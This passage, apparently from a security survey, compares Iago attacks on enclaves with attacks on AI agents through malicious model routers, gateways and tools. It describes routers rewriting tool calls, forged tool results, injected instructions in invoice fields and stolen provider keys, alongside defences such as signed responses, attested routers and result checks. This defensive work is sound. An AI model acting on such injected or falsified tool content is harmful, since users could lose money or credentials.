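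Researchers have since found flaws in LiteLLM itself. In June, *Худший кошмар параноика стал реальностью* (Antipov, 2026) reported one that could let an attacker replace a model's answers with the attacker's code. Crosley explains another, which the developers fixed in August, that let any authenticated user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. In October, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) covered two more. These reports describe what an attacker could do, not actual attacks.

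Several reports from the second half of 2026 do involve attackers or exposed data:

- In September, Huxiu's *中转站6TB”泄露* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, described a security researcher's claim to have found credentials for about 26 companies and research institutions in some 6 terabytes of router data.
- In November, the security firm Dragos said that it had put fake secrets in about two million prompts and that attackers had used some of them after the prompts went to three AI providers. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* adds that OpenRouter removed three providers.
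- Amazon's decoy servers recorded attackers using AI agents to search for exposed LiteLLM and Dify installations and steal their keys. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that little is known about any victims.

All three concern secrets that someone read or tried to steal. The nine routers in Liu and colleagues' sample are much better evidence that routers rewrite commands.

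Secrets are also easier to steal from an agent than from an enclave. The malicious kernel had to deceive the OpenSSL server to get its private key, but a router's operator can read and copy any key in an agent's context.

### Deceiving the model or deceiving the harness

ToolJack's invented tabs fit the model of an Iago attack well. The agent requested a list of open tabs, and whoever controlled the link to the browser supplied the answer. No website can decide which tabs a user has open, so the list meets even Cui and colleagues' strict condition that an outsider couldn't have set the value. The false ticker from a malicious tool also fits, as does a tool result that a router changes before it reaches the model. In each case, the model receives a false answer and chooses its next action based on it.

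A rewritten response works differently, because it bypasses the model and gives the harness a false answer. It still partly resembles an Iago attack, since the harness sends a request to an outside service and acts on the answer without checking it, much as a program does with a system call. But the harness uses a command for its intended purpose, whereas Apache used process IDs for something beyond their stated meaning.

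In another respect, a rewritten response resembles the original Iago attacks more closely than a false tool result does. The harness is fixed code, like `malloc`, so an attacker who rewrites a command knows what the harness will run, whereas one who falsifies a tool result can't be sure the model will respond as intended.

A router can change either the request to the model or the model's response, and Luo and colleagues tested both. Changed requests misdirected the agent in 98.9% of ASB tasks, compared with 89.1% for changed responses. Changed requests were less effective with code. They led to insecure code in 55.6% of the Django runs, compared with 69.0% for changed responses, and never did so in the APPS test. So deceiving the model with a changed request isn't always harder than bypassing it with a changed response, but the success of changed requests depends much more on the task.

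The two methods also call for different checks. If the provider signs the model's responses, ordinary code in the harness can catch a rewritten one by checking whether the message is the one the model produced. The same check would accept a false ticker from the attacker's own tool, because the tool did send that message.

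## Can returned results be checked for validity?

A signature can't show that a stock ticker returned by an attacker's own tool is false, so the harness has to check the ticker. Enclave engineers have had the same problem with return values since 2008, when Ports and Garfinkel suggested that checking a value would often be easier than computing it.

Memory allocation is a natural example. To allocate a new region, a kernel has to track which memory is free across the whole machine. To check the result, the program that receives the region only has to compare its address with a list of the regions it already has. A trusted supervisor that only checked results could therefore be smaller and simpler than the kernel.

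Checkoway and Shacham doubted that a supervisor could check the results of the kernel's memory management, because it might need to understand all of the algorithms and data structures the kernel uses for it.

### Two simple checks and their limits

Two comparisons stop the simplest attacks. The first checks that a returned length does not exceed the size of the buffer. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, omits this check when it calls `readlink` to find out where a link in the file system points. The kernel returns the number of bytes it wrote to OpenSSH's buffer, and OpenSSH then writes a zero after the last byte to mark the end of the text. If the buffer holds 4,096 bytes and the kernel returns 5,000, the zero overwrites memory outside the buffer.

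The second comparison checks that a new memory region does not overlap an old one. If the new region starts at address a and has length n, and the old one starts at b and has length m, they overlap when a < b + m and b < a + n.

Both checks are still in use. *More Granular, Less Trust* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents CCAegis, a system for ARM processors that hides a program's cryptographic keys from the operating system and the rest of the program. CCAegis checks the lengths that calls such as `recv` return, and checks that newly allocated memory doesn't overlap the buffer that holds the keys.

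But CCAegis can't rely on comparing addresses alone. A program uses virtual addresses, which the processor translates to physical memory using page tables. The operating system writes those tables, so it could map two different virtual addresses to the same physical memory. CCAegis therefore has trusted firmware inspect the tables as well. Before inspecting them, the firmware locks the operating system out of the tables so that it can't change them afterward.

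*BesFS* describes an attack that needs no overlap. When a program requests ordinary new memory from `mmap`, the kernel is supposed to fill it with zeros. The C library relies on this, because it treats the first eight bytes of the region as the size of a preceding block. When the program frees the region, the library subtracts this size from the region's starting address and gives back all the memory from there to the region's end. The size should be zero, but a malicious kernel can set it to another number, so that the library also gives back memory the program may still be using. Checkoway and Shacham had predicted attacks without an overlap. This one seems weaker than theirs, since it leaves the program's records in disorder but doesn't by itself run the attacker's code.

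*Ringmaster* does not check memory calls. It sends file and network requests to Linux but manages the enclave's memory with its own small trusted operating system. One reason given in the paper is that memory calls are difficult to protect against Iago attacks. Checkoway and Shacham's doubt has therefore held up fairly well for memory.

### How Emilia finds missing checks

Cui and colleagues built Emilia to measure how often ordinary programs lack the checks they would need inside an enclave. It is a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. Most fuzzers change the files or messages that a program reads. Emilia leaves those alone and changes the kernel's answers:

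1. The program runs on an ordinary Linux system and makes a system call.
2. Emilia intercepts the answer and replaces one field of it with a false value.
3. The program carries on with the false value. If it crashes, Emilia saves a copy of its memory.
4. Emilia discards duplicate crashes, and a person then works out which bug caused each of the others.

The false values are random numbers, the largest and smallest numbers that fit in the field, and numbers based on the program's source code. For example, if the code tests whether the result of `read` is below 10, Emilia tries both 9 and 10 so that the program takes each branch.

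A false value can also lead a program to make calls that it wouldn't normally make. When the web server Lighttpd receives a false error from `fstat`, which looks up a file's details, it logs a message using a `write` call. Emilia records the new call, runs the program again with the same false error, and falsifies the result of `write` too. Falsifying every result from some point onwards is simpler, but this often ends the program before it reaches the vulnerable code.

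Cui and colleagues compared the two strategies on five programs, with 30 runs of each. The more elaborate one, which used values from the source code, found 2.4 times as many distinct crashes overall. About two thirds of the gain came from one program, Memcached, where it averaged 54.8 crashes and the simpler strategy averaged 5.6. In short runs on three of the programs, the simpler strategy found more crashes.

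The main experiment took 80 hours and covered 17 applications and libraries, along with the C library they use. Emilia found 51 vulnerabilities, and WolfSSH was the only one of the 17 in which it found none. More than half (27) involved the byte count that `read` returns.

The true number is probably higher. Emilia doesn't vary the program's ordinary inputs, so it misses code that only other inputs would reach. It skips 74 system calls for memory, threads and signals because most protection systems handle these separately. It also counts only bugs that corrupt memory. Emilia would therefore have missed both the attack on `malloc` and Apache's reliance on process IDs.

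### Five classes of vulnerability

Cui and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities by what a checker would need to know to catch the false value.

| Class | What a check needs | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Static | A fixed list or range of valid values | 1 |
| Local | The arguments of the same call | 41 |
| Stateful | A record of earlier calls | 6 |
| External | Information from outside the program | 2 |
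| Channel | Evidence that a message between parts of the program is unchanged | 1 |

The OpenSSH bug is Local, because the program supplied the size of the buffer in the same call.

The Static bug is in Redis, a database. When a Linux system call fails, it returns a negative error code no lower than −4,095, which the C library converts to −1. Redis checks for −1 and for numbers that are too high. If the kernel returns −5,000, the library doesn't convert it, the value passes both of Redis's checks, and Redis looks up position −5,000 in a table. Checking the return value against a list of valid error codes would be enough to catch this.

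All six Stateful bugs involve `epoll_wait`, which a server calls to find out which of its connections need attention. The server registers each connection with a number it chooses, and the kernel later returns that number. Lighttpd uses it to look up the function that handles the connection. A malicious kernel that knows the memory layout can return a number that Lighttpd never registered. The lookup then ends in a buffer the kernel has filled, and Lighttpd runs code at an address the kernel chose. To catch this, a checker has to record which numbers the server registered.

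*Ringmaster* avoids a similar problem by keeping such values in a private table. It gives Linux only an internal reference to each one and checks the reference when Linux returns it. The references always increase, so Linux can't report the same operation as finished twice.

In the External class, both bugs involve a file's size or a position in the file. Git, for example, assumes that its settings file won't change while Git is working. Another program could legitimately change the file, so Git can't use its own records to check whether the kernel's answer is true. Time and randomness are also in this class. Cui and colleagues consider such values infeasible or impossible to verify unless the trusted code duplicates what the kernel does.

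The Channel bug occurs in Memcached, where one thread sends a number to another through the kernel. The kernel can change the number on the way, and the remedy is cryptographic.

Of the 51 bugs, 42 (82.4%) are Static or Local. Checks for these are stateless, meaning they need no record of earlier calls, and a single layer of software can perform them for every program. But the percentage describes bugs that a fuzzer found by making programs crash, so it doesn't mean that simple checks would stop 82.4% of attacks or verify 82.4% of return values.

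### How checks go wrong

Simple checks are easy to get wrong. An enclave runtime is the software that carries data between an enclave and its host, and it is supposed to check that data on the way. In *A Tale of Two Worlds*, Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues (2019) read the code of eight open-source runtimes, including those of Intel, Microsoft and Google, and found 35 vulnerabilities of ten kinds. One kind, unchecked return values, still affected five of the eight runtimes six years after the Iago paper.

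Some of the flaws were missing checks. Programs often send a long buffer in pieces, using the number of bytes sent, which `write` returns, to decide where the next piece starts. The SGX-LKL runtime passed this number to the program without checking it. When Van Bulck and colleagues made the host report more bytes than it had written, the program moved past the end of its buffer and sent out secret memory.

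Microsoft's runtime made the same request to the host twice. The first answer gave the size of a report, which the runtime used to set aside a buffer. The second answer filled the buffer and gave the size again. The host could return a larger size the second time, which leaked up to 10 kilobytes of memory in a test with one of Microsoft's sample programs.

In other cases, the runtime had a check, but it was faulty:

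- Google's Asylo and another runtime, Graphene-SGX, rejected a buffer supplied by the host if it lay completely inside the enclave. They should have accepted it only if it lay completely outside. A buffer that began one byte before the enclave and continued into it passed the check.
- Fortanix's runtime calculated the end of a buffer as start + length. On a 64-bit machine, the sum wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so a buffer that reached into the enclave could appear to end safely below it. The runtime is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, but Rust doesn't catch this one by default in finished programs.
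- Graphene-SGX checked an address in memory shared with the host, then read the address again to use it. The host could change it in between.

Intel's runtime measured the length of a text before checking where the text was, which let an attacker extract an encryption key after an average of 881 encryptions. Microsoft's developers apparently tried to adopt the fix that Van Bulck and colleagues had recommended to Intel, but they left out the byte that marks the end of the text, which created a more dangerous flaw than the one they wanted to avoid.

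Cui and colleagues found similar results two years later when they reviewed six forwarding layers, which pass a protected program's system calls to the host. None checked Static values. Only Graphene-SGX dealt with every Local and Stateful value, mainly because it answers most system calls inside the enclave and sends just 37 kinds of request to the host. Its developers had fixed a flaw in its handling of `read` in April 2019.

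The other five did less well. SGX-SQLite had two exploitable Local bugs and SGX-Tor had a Stateful one. mbedtls-SGX also lacked checks, but the application happened not to depend on them. In Virtual Ghost, the layer itself was vulnerable because it copied as many bytes as the host claimed to have sent. Asylo had two bugs of the same sort, which Google fixed after Cui and colleagues reported them, but it still lacked several checks that its applications might need. So software written with a malicious host in mind lacked most of the protection that simple checks could have provided.

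### A file system with a proof

*BesFS* defines how a file system should behave and treats any departure from that as an attack, rather than trying to list every possible attack.

BesFS keeps its own record inside the enclave of which paths exist, how large each file is, which files are open and how far the program has read in each. It specifies when each of 15 basic operations is allowed and how the record must change. If a program has read the first 200 bytes of a 1,000-byte file and requests another 100, it should receive bytes 201 to 300, and the record should then show that it has read 300. If the operating system's result doesn't fit, BesFS stops the program.

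This catches attacks that encryption alone doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, an enclave adds its votes to a log file. The operating system returns an error code meaning that the log doesn't exist, so the program creates an empty one, as if there were no earlier log. The attack works without the operating system reading or changing any encrypted data. Two of the four enclave systems that the developers examined passed such error codes on unchecked. BesFS has the path in its record, so it can detect that the error is false.

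The central theorem, slightly simplified, is:

good(S) ∧ preᵢ(S) ∧ (S →ᵢ S′) ⇒ τᵢ(S, S′) ∧ good(S′)

S is the record before operation i, and S′ is the record after it. A record is good if it obeys five rules, one of which is that no two paths share an identifier. The condition preᵢ means the operation is allowed, and τᵢ means the record changed as specified. So an allowed operation that starts from a good record always produces the specified change and another good record, whatever the operating system returns. A second theorem extends this to any sequence of operations.

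The developers wrote the proof in Coq, a program that checks every step. The first version of *BesFS*, from July 2018, had 118 lemmas, or intermediate results. The later version has 167, in 4,625 lines.

The proof applies to the version of BesFS written in Coq. Enclaves run a 1,449-line C version that the developers translated by hand, so a translation mistake could introduce a flaw that the proof doesn't cover. BesFS also doesn't support symbolic links or check timestamps. It worked with 31 benchmark and real programs, which suggests that these restrictions are tolerable.

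BesFS partly answers Checkoway and Shacham's question about how much state a checker must keep. Its record grows with the number and size of the files, but it doesn't need a history of every call, and it can check most results as soon as they arrive. Both are possible because only the program is supposed to change these files.

### The same classes for agents

Each of the five classes has a counterpart for agents, although the checks tend to catch less.

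| Class | Check on a tool result | Example it would catch | Example it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Does it fit the declared format and range? | Humidity of 140% | A plausible but wrong temperature |
| Local | Does it match the request? | Weather for Boston when the agent asked for New York | A wrong temperature labelled "New York" |
| Stateful | Does it agree with earlier results? | A changed basket identifier | A false identifier in the first result |
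| External | Does an independent source agree? | A share price far from the exchange's own figure | A price that the attacker falsified in both places |
| Channel | Did it arrive unchanged? | A sub-agent's report altered on the way | A report from a sub-agent that was itself deceived |

Static checks are the easiest to add, because the Model Context Protocol already supports them. They work well for numbers and fixed lists. But for a free-text field, the check may only confirm that the value is text, so an attacker's instruction could pass.

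A local check works only if the result contains something the harness can compare with the user's request. In the attack that replaced Netflix's ticker with Nike's, this might be a company name, which the harness could compare with the name the user gave. Comparing the result only with the tool call wouldn't help, because the call contained Nike's ticker.

For Stateful checks, the harness should keep the record outside the model's context so that text like Choi and colleagues' forged tool call can't get into it. The record could also expose some false errors, much as the one in BesFS does. If a server reports that a file doesn't exist a moment after the agent created it, the harness has good reason to stop.

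But agents often work with data that other people can change. A colleague may have deleted the file, or a price may have moved since the last request. BesFS can stop the program at any inconsistency because its files have only one legitimate user. An agent that did the same in a shared mailbox or software project would often stop because of legitimate changes. A harness could limit strict checks to data that only the agent should change, and show other differences to the user.

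Only two of the 51 bugs in Emilia's results involved external values, but these are probably the largest class for agents. People give agents tools mostly to find out things the agent doesn't already know, such as what is in the mailbox or what the weather is, so the answer is in neither the request nor the history. The 82.4% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much simple checks would protect an agent.

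*Ringmaster* has the same difficulty with data from cameras, other sensors and ordinary Linux programs. It leaves these checks to each application and mentions watermarks for laser sensors as one possibility. A drone's flight controller may not be able to tell whether an instruction from Linux is genuine, but it can reject one that fails its own validity test and use a backup.

### Reading the result back

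Another way to check a tool is to look at the state of the world after it has acted. If a tool reports that it has sent a payment, the harness can request recent transactions from the bank and look for the payment. This would expose a tool that reported success without doing anything, or one that changed the amount.

The second request has to go through something the attacker doesn't control, because a tool that misreported the payment can also return a false list. Even then, the money may be gone by the time the harness finds a wrong payment. If the bank lets customers prepare a payment and confirm it later, the harness can read back the prepared payment and compare it with the original request before confirming it.

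Checking a web page before using it involves the same risk as Graphene-SGX's double read. If a harness fetches a page, finds it harmless and lets the agent fetch it again, the server can return something different the second time. As with enclaves, the solution is to copy the data once, check the copy and use only that copy.

### The invoice

In the invoice example, a gateway replaces the account number on a genuine 1,200-euro invoice from Acme with the attacker's. A format check would reject a negative amount or a missing account number. It can also check many European account numbers for errors, because they follow the IBAN standard, which includes two check digits calculated from the rest of the number. This catches nearly all typing errors, but the attacker's number passes because it belongs to a real account.

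Comparing the invoice with the request doesn't help either. The user wanted to pay Acme's latest invoice, and this is it. The items still add up to 1,200 euros because the gateway didn't change them.

Comparing the account number with those on earlier invoices may work, if there are any. A changed number is a good reason to hold the payment and contact Acme, though it isn't proof of an attack, because suppliers sometimes change banks.

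Reading the payment back would miss the mistake, because the bank's record would show 1,200 euros sent to the account that the agent specified. This check can catch a payment tool that returns false results, but here the false number came from the mail gateway.

The remaining option is to check against an independent source. The user's company might have Acme's number in a list of approved suppliers, or the bank might compare the name "Acme" with the name on the account. Either check could stop the payment.

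System calls are easier to check because they have a specification. BesFS has precise rules because the POSIX standard describes how files should behave, and the program's own actions determine most of the right answers. No standard determines which account number Acme will print on its invoice. The only way to check a web page's contents is to get the page from somewhere, which is the job the agent gave to the tool. Checking the result is then no easier than computing it, so Ports and Garfinkel's advantage disappears.

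Checking returned results still works for some tools. A program may need hours to find a timetable without clashes, but the harness can check the timetable in a moment. The same is true of a formal proof or the solution to an equation. The harness can check each of these results against the question itself, so it doesn't matter who supplied them.

For everything else, a second source helps only if the attacker doesn't control it too. Li and colleagues' malicious "validator" of financial data, for example, added 10% to every share price. If an agent looks up Acme's earlier invoices through the same mail gateway, they may all show the attacker's account number. Calling Acme is a better check, as long as the phone number doesn't come from the invoice.

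## Can signatures and attested hardware show where a result came from?

Calling Acme is a good check because the user chooses the number and so knows who should answer. Cryptography can give software a similar assurance, even if an attacker carries the messages. A signature can show who produced a message, and an attestation can show which code is running at the other end. Enclave engineers rely on these methods for almost everything an enclave stores on disk or sends over a network.

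### Storing data on an untrusted disk

A confidential virtual machine, the kind of enclave that covers a whole virtual machine, hides its memory from the cloud provider, but the disk still belongs to the provider. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026), in *CVM-STORE*, describe a storage system that detects several kinds of tampering by a malicious provider:

- Changing a block of data. CVM-Store encrypts the data and adds an authentication tag, a short code computed from the data and a secret key. The provider doesn't have the key, so it can't produce a tag that matches the changed data.
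- Swapping blocks. If the provider returns block 9 when the program requested block 7, the tag may still be valid. For files, CVM-Store combines the tags in a hash tree, which ties each block to its position.
- Restoring an old copy of the disk. The old data has valid tags in the right positions. CVM-Store detects it with a counter that the provider can't turn back.

To see how a hash tree works, take a file with four blocks whose tags are t₁ to t₄. A simple tree has this value at its top, or root:

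root = H(H(t₁ ‖ t₂) ‖ H(t₃ ‖ t₄))

H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. To check block 3, the program recomputes the root from the block's tag, the tag t₄ and the hash of the first pair, then compares the result with the root it trusts. With a tree like this, checking one block of a million-block file takes only about 20 extra values.

Any change to a block changes the tree's root, so CVM-Store uses the tree only for files that programs write once. In a log, each entry carries its own counter value and the previous entry's, so a missing or reordered entry breaks the chain.

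Restoring an old copy of the disk can erase the latest audit log records or bring back a backdoor that the owner had fixed in the model weights. Nothing on the disk can reveal this, because the whole disk is out of date. CVM-Store therefore writes counter values into the data and keeps the latest value with a trusted service outside the provider's control. When the machine starts, it compares the disk's counter values with the one the service holds.

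Contacting that service after every write would be slow, so CVM-Store groups writes into epochs and confirms one epoch at a time. If the provider forces a crash, the machine can lose its most recent writes, up to one epoch of them in the safer mode and two in the faster one.

The machine also needs its encryption key, which the user has to deliver without showing it to the provider. This is where attestation comes in:

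1. When the virtual machine starts, it generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. The user sends it a nonce, a random number used only once.
3. The processor signs a report that covers the machine's software, its public key and the nonce. The nonce shows that the report isn't an old one.
4. A verifier the user trusts checks the report. The user then encrypts the storage key so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

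The whole exchange takes about 188 milliseconds. With all these protections on, CVM-Store wrote large objects within about 1% of the disk's raw speed and read them within 1% to 19% of it.

The encryption doesn't cover everything the disk returns. When a disk finishes an operation, it reports a number that identifies the request, and the driver looks up the request in a table by that number. The driver software that CVM-Store builds on was written for trusted disks, so Sommer and colleagues had to add a check that the number is within the table's range, the same sort of check that Redis lacked for its return values.

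### Data that someone else wrote

TLS gives network traffic similar protection. It authenticates each message and uses random numbers to prevent an attacker from replaying an old session, which works as long as the numbers are new for each session. *Ringmaster* uses an encrypted connection this way so that a drone's flight controller can detect whether the untrusted copy of Linux has altered its orders.

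CVM-Store's task is easier because the same machine writes the data and later reads it, whereas an agent mostly reads data written by others. A tag made with a shared key is less useful for such data, since anyone who can check the tag can also forge one. Digital signatures solve this with two keys: the author signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one.

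TLS doesn't do this for a stored message, because its protection ends wherever a gateway or router decrypts the traffic.

### Signing the model's tool calls

Luo and colleagues designed a signature scheme called sign-c for the connection between the harness and the model. The provider runs a signing gateway in front of the model, and the user runs a small program, the shim, next to the agent. A response then goes through these steps:

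1. The shim signs the agent's request and sends it through the router. The gateway checks the signature.
2. The model produces a response.
3. The gateway extracts the tool calls in order, with the identifier, name and arguments of each, and the reason the model stopped. It leaves out the text written for the user.
4. The gateway converts these fields to a standard form and signs them.
5. The router forwards the response.
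6. The shim converts the fields it received to the same form and checks them against the signature. If they don't match, it rejects the response before the agent can act on it.

More exactly, the gateway signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t is the turn, q is the request, c contains the tool calls and the stopping reason, κ converts each to its standard form, and H is a hash function. Including s and t keeps a router from replaying an old response. Including q keeps it from pairing a genuine response with a different request.

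Signing the whole message would be simpler, but even honest routers often reorder the fields of a JSON message or change its spacing. These edits preserve the meaning but change the bytes, so the signature no longer matches. Encrypting the whole message wouldn't work either, because the router needs to read the model's name to know where to send the message. Luo and colleagues took the idea of signing selected parts from DKIM, a standard that lets an email's sending domain sign the message so that the recipient can check it regardless of which servers it passed through.

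A malicious router could still delete the signature, making the response look as if it came from a provider that doesn't sign. To prevent this, the shim stores in advance the provider's public key and a record that the provider signs its responses. This is known as pinning. The shim then treats a missing signature as an error, so the router can interfere only by refusing to forward messages, which the user will notice. The pinned information has to reach the shim by a route the router doesn't control, such as a direct connection to the provider's website. If the router's operator also supplies the user's software, pinning may not help.

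In Luo and colleagues' tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and none of the 694 unaltered AgentDojo responses. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to a model call that took about 17.8 seconds, or 0.0167%. But the tests covered only rearranged fields and changed spacing on one router, new-api. They didn't cover routers that reassemble streamed responses or convert between providers' formats, and people often use routers for that conversion.

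The agents also completed 80.9% of their AgentDojo tasks with sign-c, compared with 87.2% with no attack and no defence. Luo and colleagues don't explain the difference. If sign-c never rejected an unaltered response, perhaps rejecting an altered one sometimes interrupted the task.

sign-c doesn't sign ordinary text, so an agent that runs code from the text of a response would need an extended version. It also can't work without the provider. When Luo and colleagues wrote their paper, providers attached no signatures of this kind.

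### A router inside an enclave

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, avoid needing the provider's help by changing the router. Their design, called AEGIS, puts the message-handling part of the router in an enclave, which forwards messages unchanged. The operator's ordinary software still checks who the customer is, chooses an account with the provider and sends the bill, but it receives only encrypted messages and usage figures. The enclave's code includes the list of addresses it may send messages to, so the operator can't add one.

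A small program on the user's machine checks the enclave before it sends any request. It requires all of the following:

- The hardware maker's signature on the attestation is valid, and the enclave isn't in debugging mode.
- The measurement, a hash of the code in the enclave, matches the code that the user approved.
- The attestation contains the nonce that the program has just sent.
- The attestation contains a hash of this connection's certificate. Otherwise, the operator could show a report from a genuine enclave while handling the connection with other software.

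Xie and colleagues point out that an attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless. Someone still has to read the code, so the researchers kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make this practical. A user can rebuild it from source and check that the measurement is the same. In a small trial, the researchers planted ten flaws in the code. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a flaw in the clean version.

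They also tried the attacks that Liu and colleagues described for malicious routers, including rewritten commands, substituted packages and stolen credentials. All of them worked on an ordinary router, but AEGIS blocked them. The median delay for a small request was 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay took 3.7 milliseconds outside an enclave, so the enclave added 2.0 milliseconds. A one-megabyte request took 52 milliseconds.

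The operator can still see the size and timing of each encrypted message. Xie and colleagues warn that an observer can use these to work out the token lengths in a streamed response and reconstruct some of the text, and that a router's operator is unusually well placed to do so. The enclave could pad the messages to hide their sizes, but the current version doesn't.

A provider can offer sign-c even if the router's operator is dishonest, whereas AEGIS requires the operator to install it. A dishonest operator won't, but a user can refuse any router that fails the check. AEGIS also handles streaming better, because it protects each piece of a response as it arrives. The sign-c signature covers the stopping reason, which comes at the end, so the shim presumably has to hold back every tool call until the response is complete.

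Neither can correct a tool result that was false before it reached the harness.

### Attesting the agent and its tools

A user who runs an agent in the cloud also has to trust the machine the harness runs on. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a platform that runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and runs the model on a graphics processor with protected memory. After each task, the user receives a report that identifies the platform, the model, the agent's code, its rules, the user's input and the result.

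Attesting everything for every task would take too long. In tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega stores and reuses these measurements, so later tasks mainly require measuring the new input and output, which takes about 200 milliseconds.

Bodea and colleagues used the protocol-checking program Tamarin to prove that if a user accepts a report, a genuine copy of Omega computed the result. The proof covers the design, but the prototype they tested lacked the hardware barriers meant to separate agents from the platform inside the virtual machine. They estimate that these barriers would slow an agent by at most 0.03%. Each turn took 36% longer on average than with ordinary containers, but 5% to 20% less time than with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent.

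Omega also authenticates and measures tools before an agent uses them, which can catch a substituted tool. After that, it assumes the tool behaves as expected. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) runs third-party applications in their own protected virtual machines, on the same device as the agent and the model. Each machine can then check what code the others are running. The measured slowdown was less than 5.15%, but the test used a prototype board because no commercial hardware with the necessary Arm extension was available.

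If a weather tool ran on attested hardware, an agent could confirm that the tool was the version the user had approved. But the tool would still get the temperature from another source, and the attestation wouldn't show whether that source was right.

### Does anyone sign tool results yet?

The Model Context Protocol is the most widely used protocol for tools. Its current specification lists fields for text, structured data and an error flag in a tool result, but none for a signature. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July 2026 version, doesn't include signing either. That version is still current in December 2026, since the project plans to release the next one on March 30, 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

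Model Context Protocol servers are supposed to identify themselves in each result, but they choose their own names. The specification warns that two servers can have the same name and that clients shouldn't use it to tell them apart. The July version also lets servers mark certain responses, such as their list of tools, as suitable for shared caches. A client might then receive a copy from an intermediary, with nothing in the message to show that the copy is accurate.

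Most work on signatures concerns tool definitions, which contain a tool's name, description and expected inputs. It aims to prevent a "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool's definition after the user has approved it.

- Bhatt (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed signed definitions with version numbers, so that a client can detect a change.
- Another proposal would require servers to publish a hash of every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) reported in May that the protocol hadn't adopted it, and it isn't among the July changes. MCP Hangar had built most of it into its own software anyway.
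- Assay's *SPEC Tool Signing v1* defines a format for signed definitions. Like sign-c, it converts the content to a standard form first.
- Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* keeps a hash of each tool's description and input format and raises an alert if either changes.

A signed definition doesn't protect the results, because a server can leave its definition as the user approved it and still return a false share price.

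In *MCPS*, Sharif (2026) proposes signing every message and protecting against replay. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many internet standards. When Sharif submitted the first version in March, the IETF's page for it listed no responsible area director. Sharif submitted a second version in August.

A server could also use HTTP Message Signatures, a general web standard from 2024. The server can sign chosen parts of a response, including a hash of the body, so that a gateway forwarding the response can't change those parts undetected. Luo and colleagues reject the standard for model responses because routers reformat those responses. That objection matters less for a gateway that passes on a tool result unchanged. The July changes to the Model Context Protocol don't require these signatures.

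### Proving what a website served

When a tool's server fetches a web page and passes the text to the agent, the server's TLS connection to the website can't prove to the agent that the text is genuine. The website and the tool share the connection's secret keys, so the tool could have written and authenticated any page itself.

Some systems, such as TLSNotary, use a second party so that the tool can't forge a page alone. The tool and the second party each hold only part of the tool's keys, so they have to work together to communicate with the website. The second party can confirm what the website sent, but the agent's user has to trust that the two aren't conspiring. It's usually simpler for the harness to fetch the page itself, unless the page requires a login that only the tool has.

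A proof like this would show if a tool had changed a page. But it would still be valid if the page itself contained a malicious instruction or a forged comment.

### What the harness has to check

The model can't verify a signature by reading it, and if it called a tool to do the calculation, the tool's answer would only be more text. A stranger can write "signature verified" in an email, and Choi and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model may well mistake this for the tool's output. Ordinary code in the harness therefore has to check a signed result before the model sees it.

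A useful check needs at least these steps:

1. Find the public key that the harness has pinned for this tool. A key that comes with the message isn't good enough. Assay's signature format has a field for the public key, for example, and an attacker could put their own key there and sign with it.
2. Reject the result if the signature is missing or wrong.
3. Check that the signature covers the request as well as the answer. Otherwise, a gateway could return a properly signed forecast for Boston when the agent requested one for New York.
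4. Check the nonce, so that yesterday's answer can't pass as today's.
5. Give the model only the fields that the signature covers.

A signing key has to be stored where the attacker can't reach it. In Preamble's ToolJack attack, a malicious program had already stolen the user's session credentials from the computer. It might also have been able to steal a signing key from the browser extension, unless the computer kept the key in separate hardware.

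### A signed invoice

Suppose the user's mail service signs every record it returns, including the sender, amount, account number and notes field of an invoice. Acme could also sign the invoice before sending it. The two signatures would protect against different attackers.

| Attack | Mail service's signature | Acme's signature |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway changes the account number | Invalid | Invalid |
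| A malicious mail service changes the account number | Valid | Invalid |
| A stranger sends an invoice with an instruction in the notes field | Valid | Missing |
| An intruder at Acme sends an invoice with a false account number | Valid | Valid, if the intruder can use Acme's key |

The mail service's signature is enough to stop the gateway attack that passed many of the earlier checks, because the harness would reject any record altered in transit.

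The mail service's signature doesn't stop the stranger's invoice, because the service really did receive it. The signature confirms only that the invoice is exactly as the stranger wrote it. The harness has a reason not to pay, since Acme didn't sign the invoice. But if the harness passes the invoice to the model anyway, the model will still read the instruction in it, and many agents have to read mail from people they don't know.

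A malicious mail service can sign a false record as easily as a true one. Only Acme's signature would reveal the change, and to check it, the user's company would need to have obtained Acme's public key without relying on the mail service. The company could have kept Acme's account number on file instead, but a key is more useful because it can also verify a signed invoice with a new account number when Acme changes banks.

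DKIM offers a partial version of this for email. If Acme's mail domain signs its messages and the tool returns the complete original email, the harness could check the signature itself and easily detect whether a gateway or mail service had changed an account number in the signed text. A tool that returns only a list of fields has usually discarded the data needed for this check. DKIM also identifies only the domain, so an attacker who registers a name that looks like Acme's can send invoices with valid signatures.

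The router to the model could still change the account number after the harness has checked the invoice. Authenticating the agent's requests, as sign-c does, would help if the authentication covered the tool results inside them. The harness could also keep the signed record and compare its account number with the one in the payment the model requests. This check would also catch a mistake by the model.

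A signature can't help if the intruder at Acme has the company's key. The invoice would come from Acme but contain a false account number, and the user would have to learn this from someone at Acme whom the intruder hadn't fooled.

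## Can an agent be built so that a false result does little harm?

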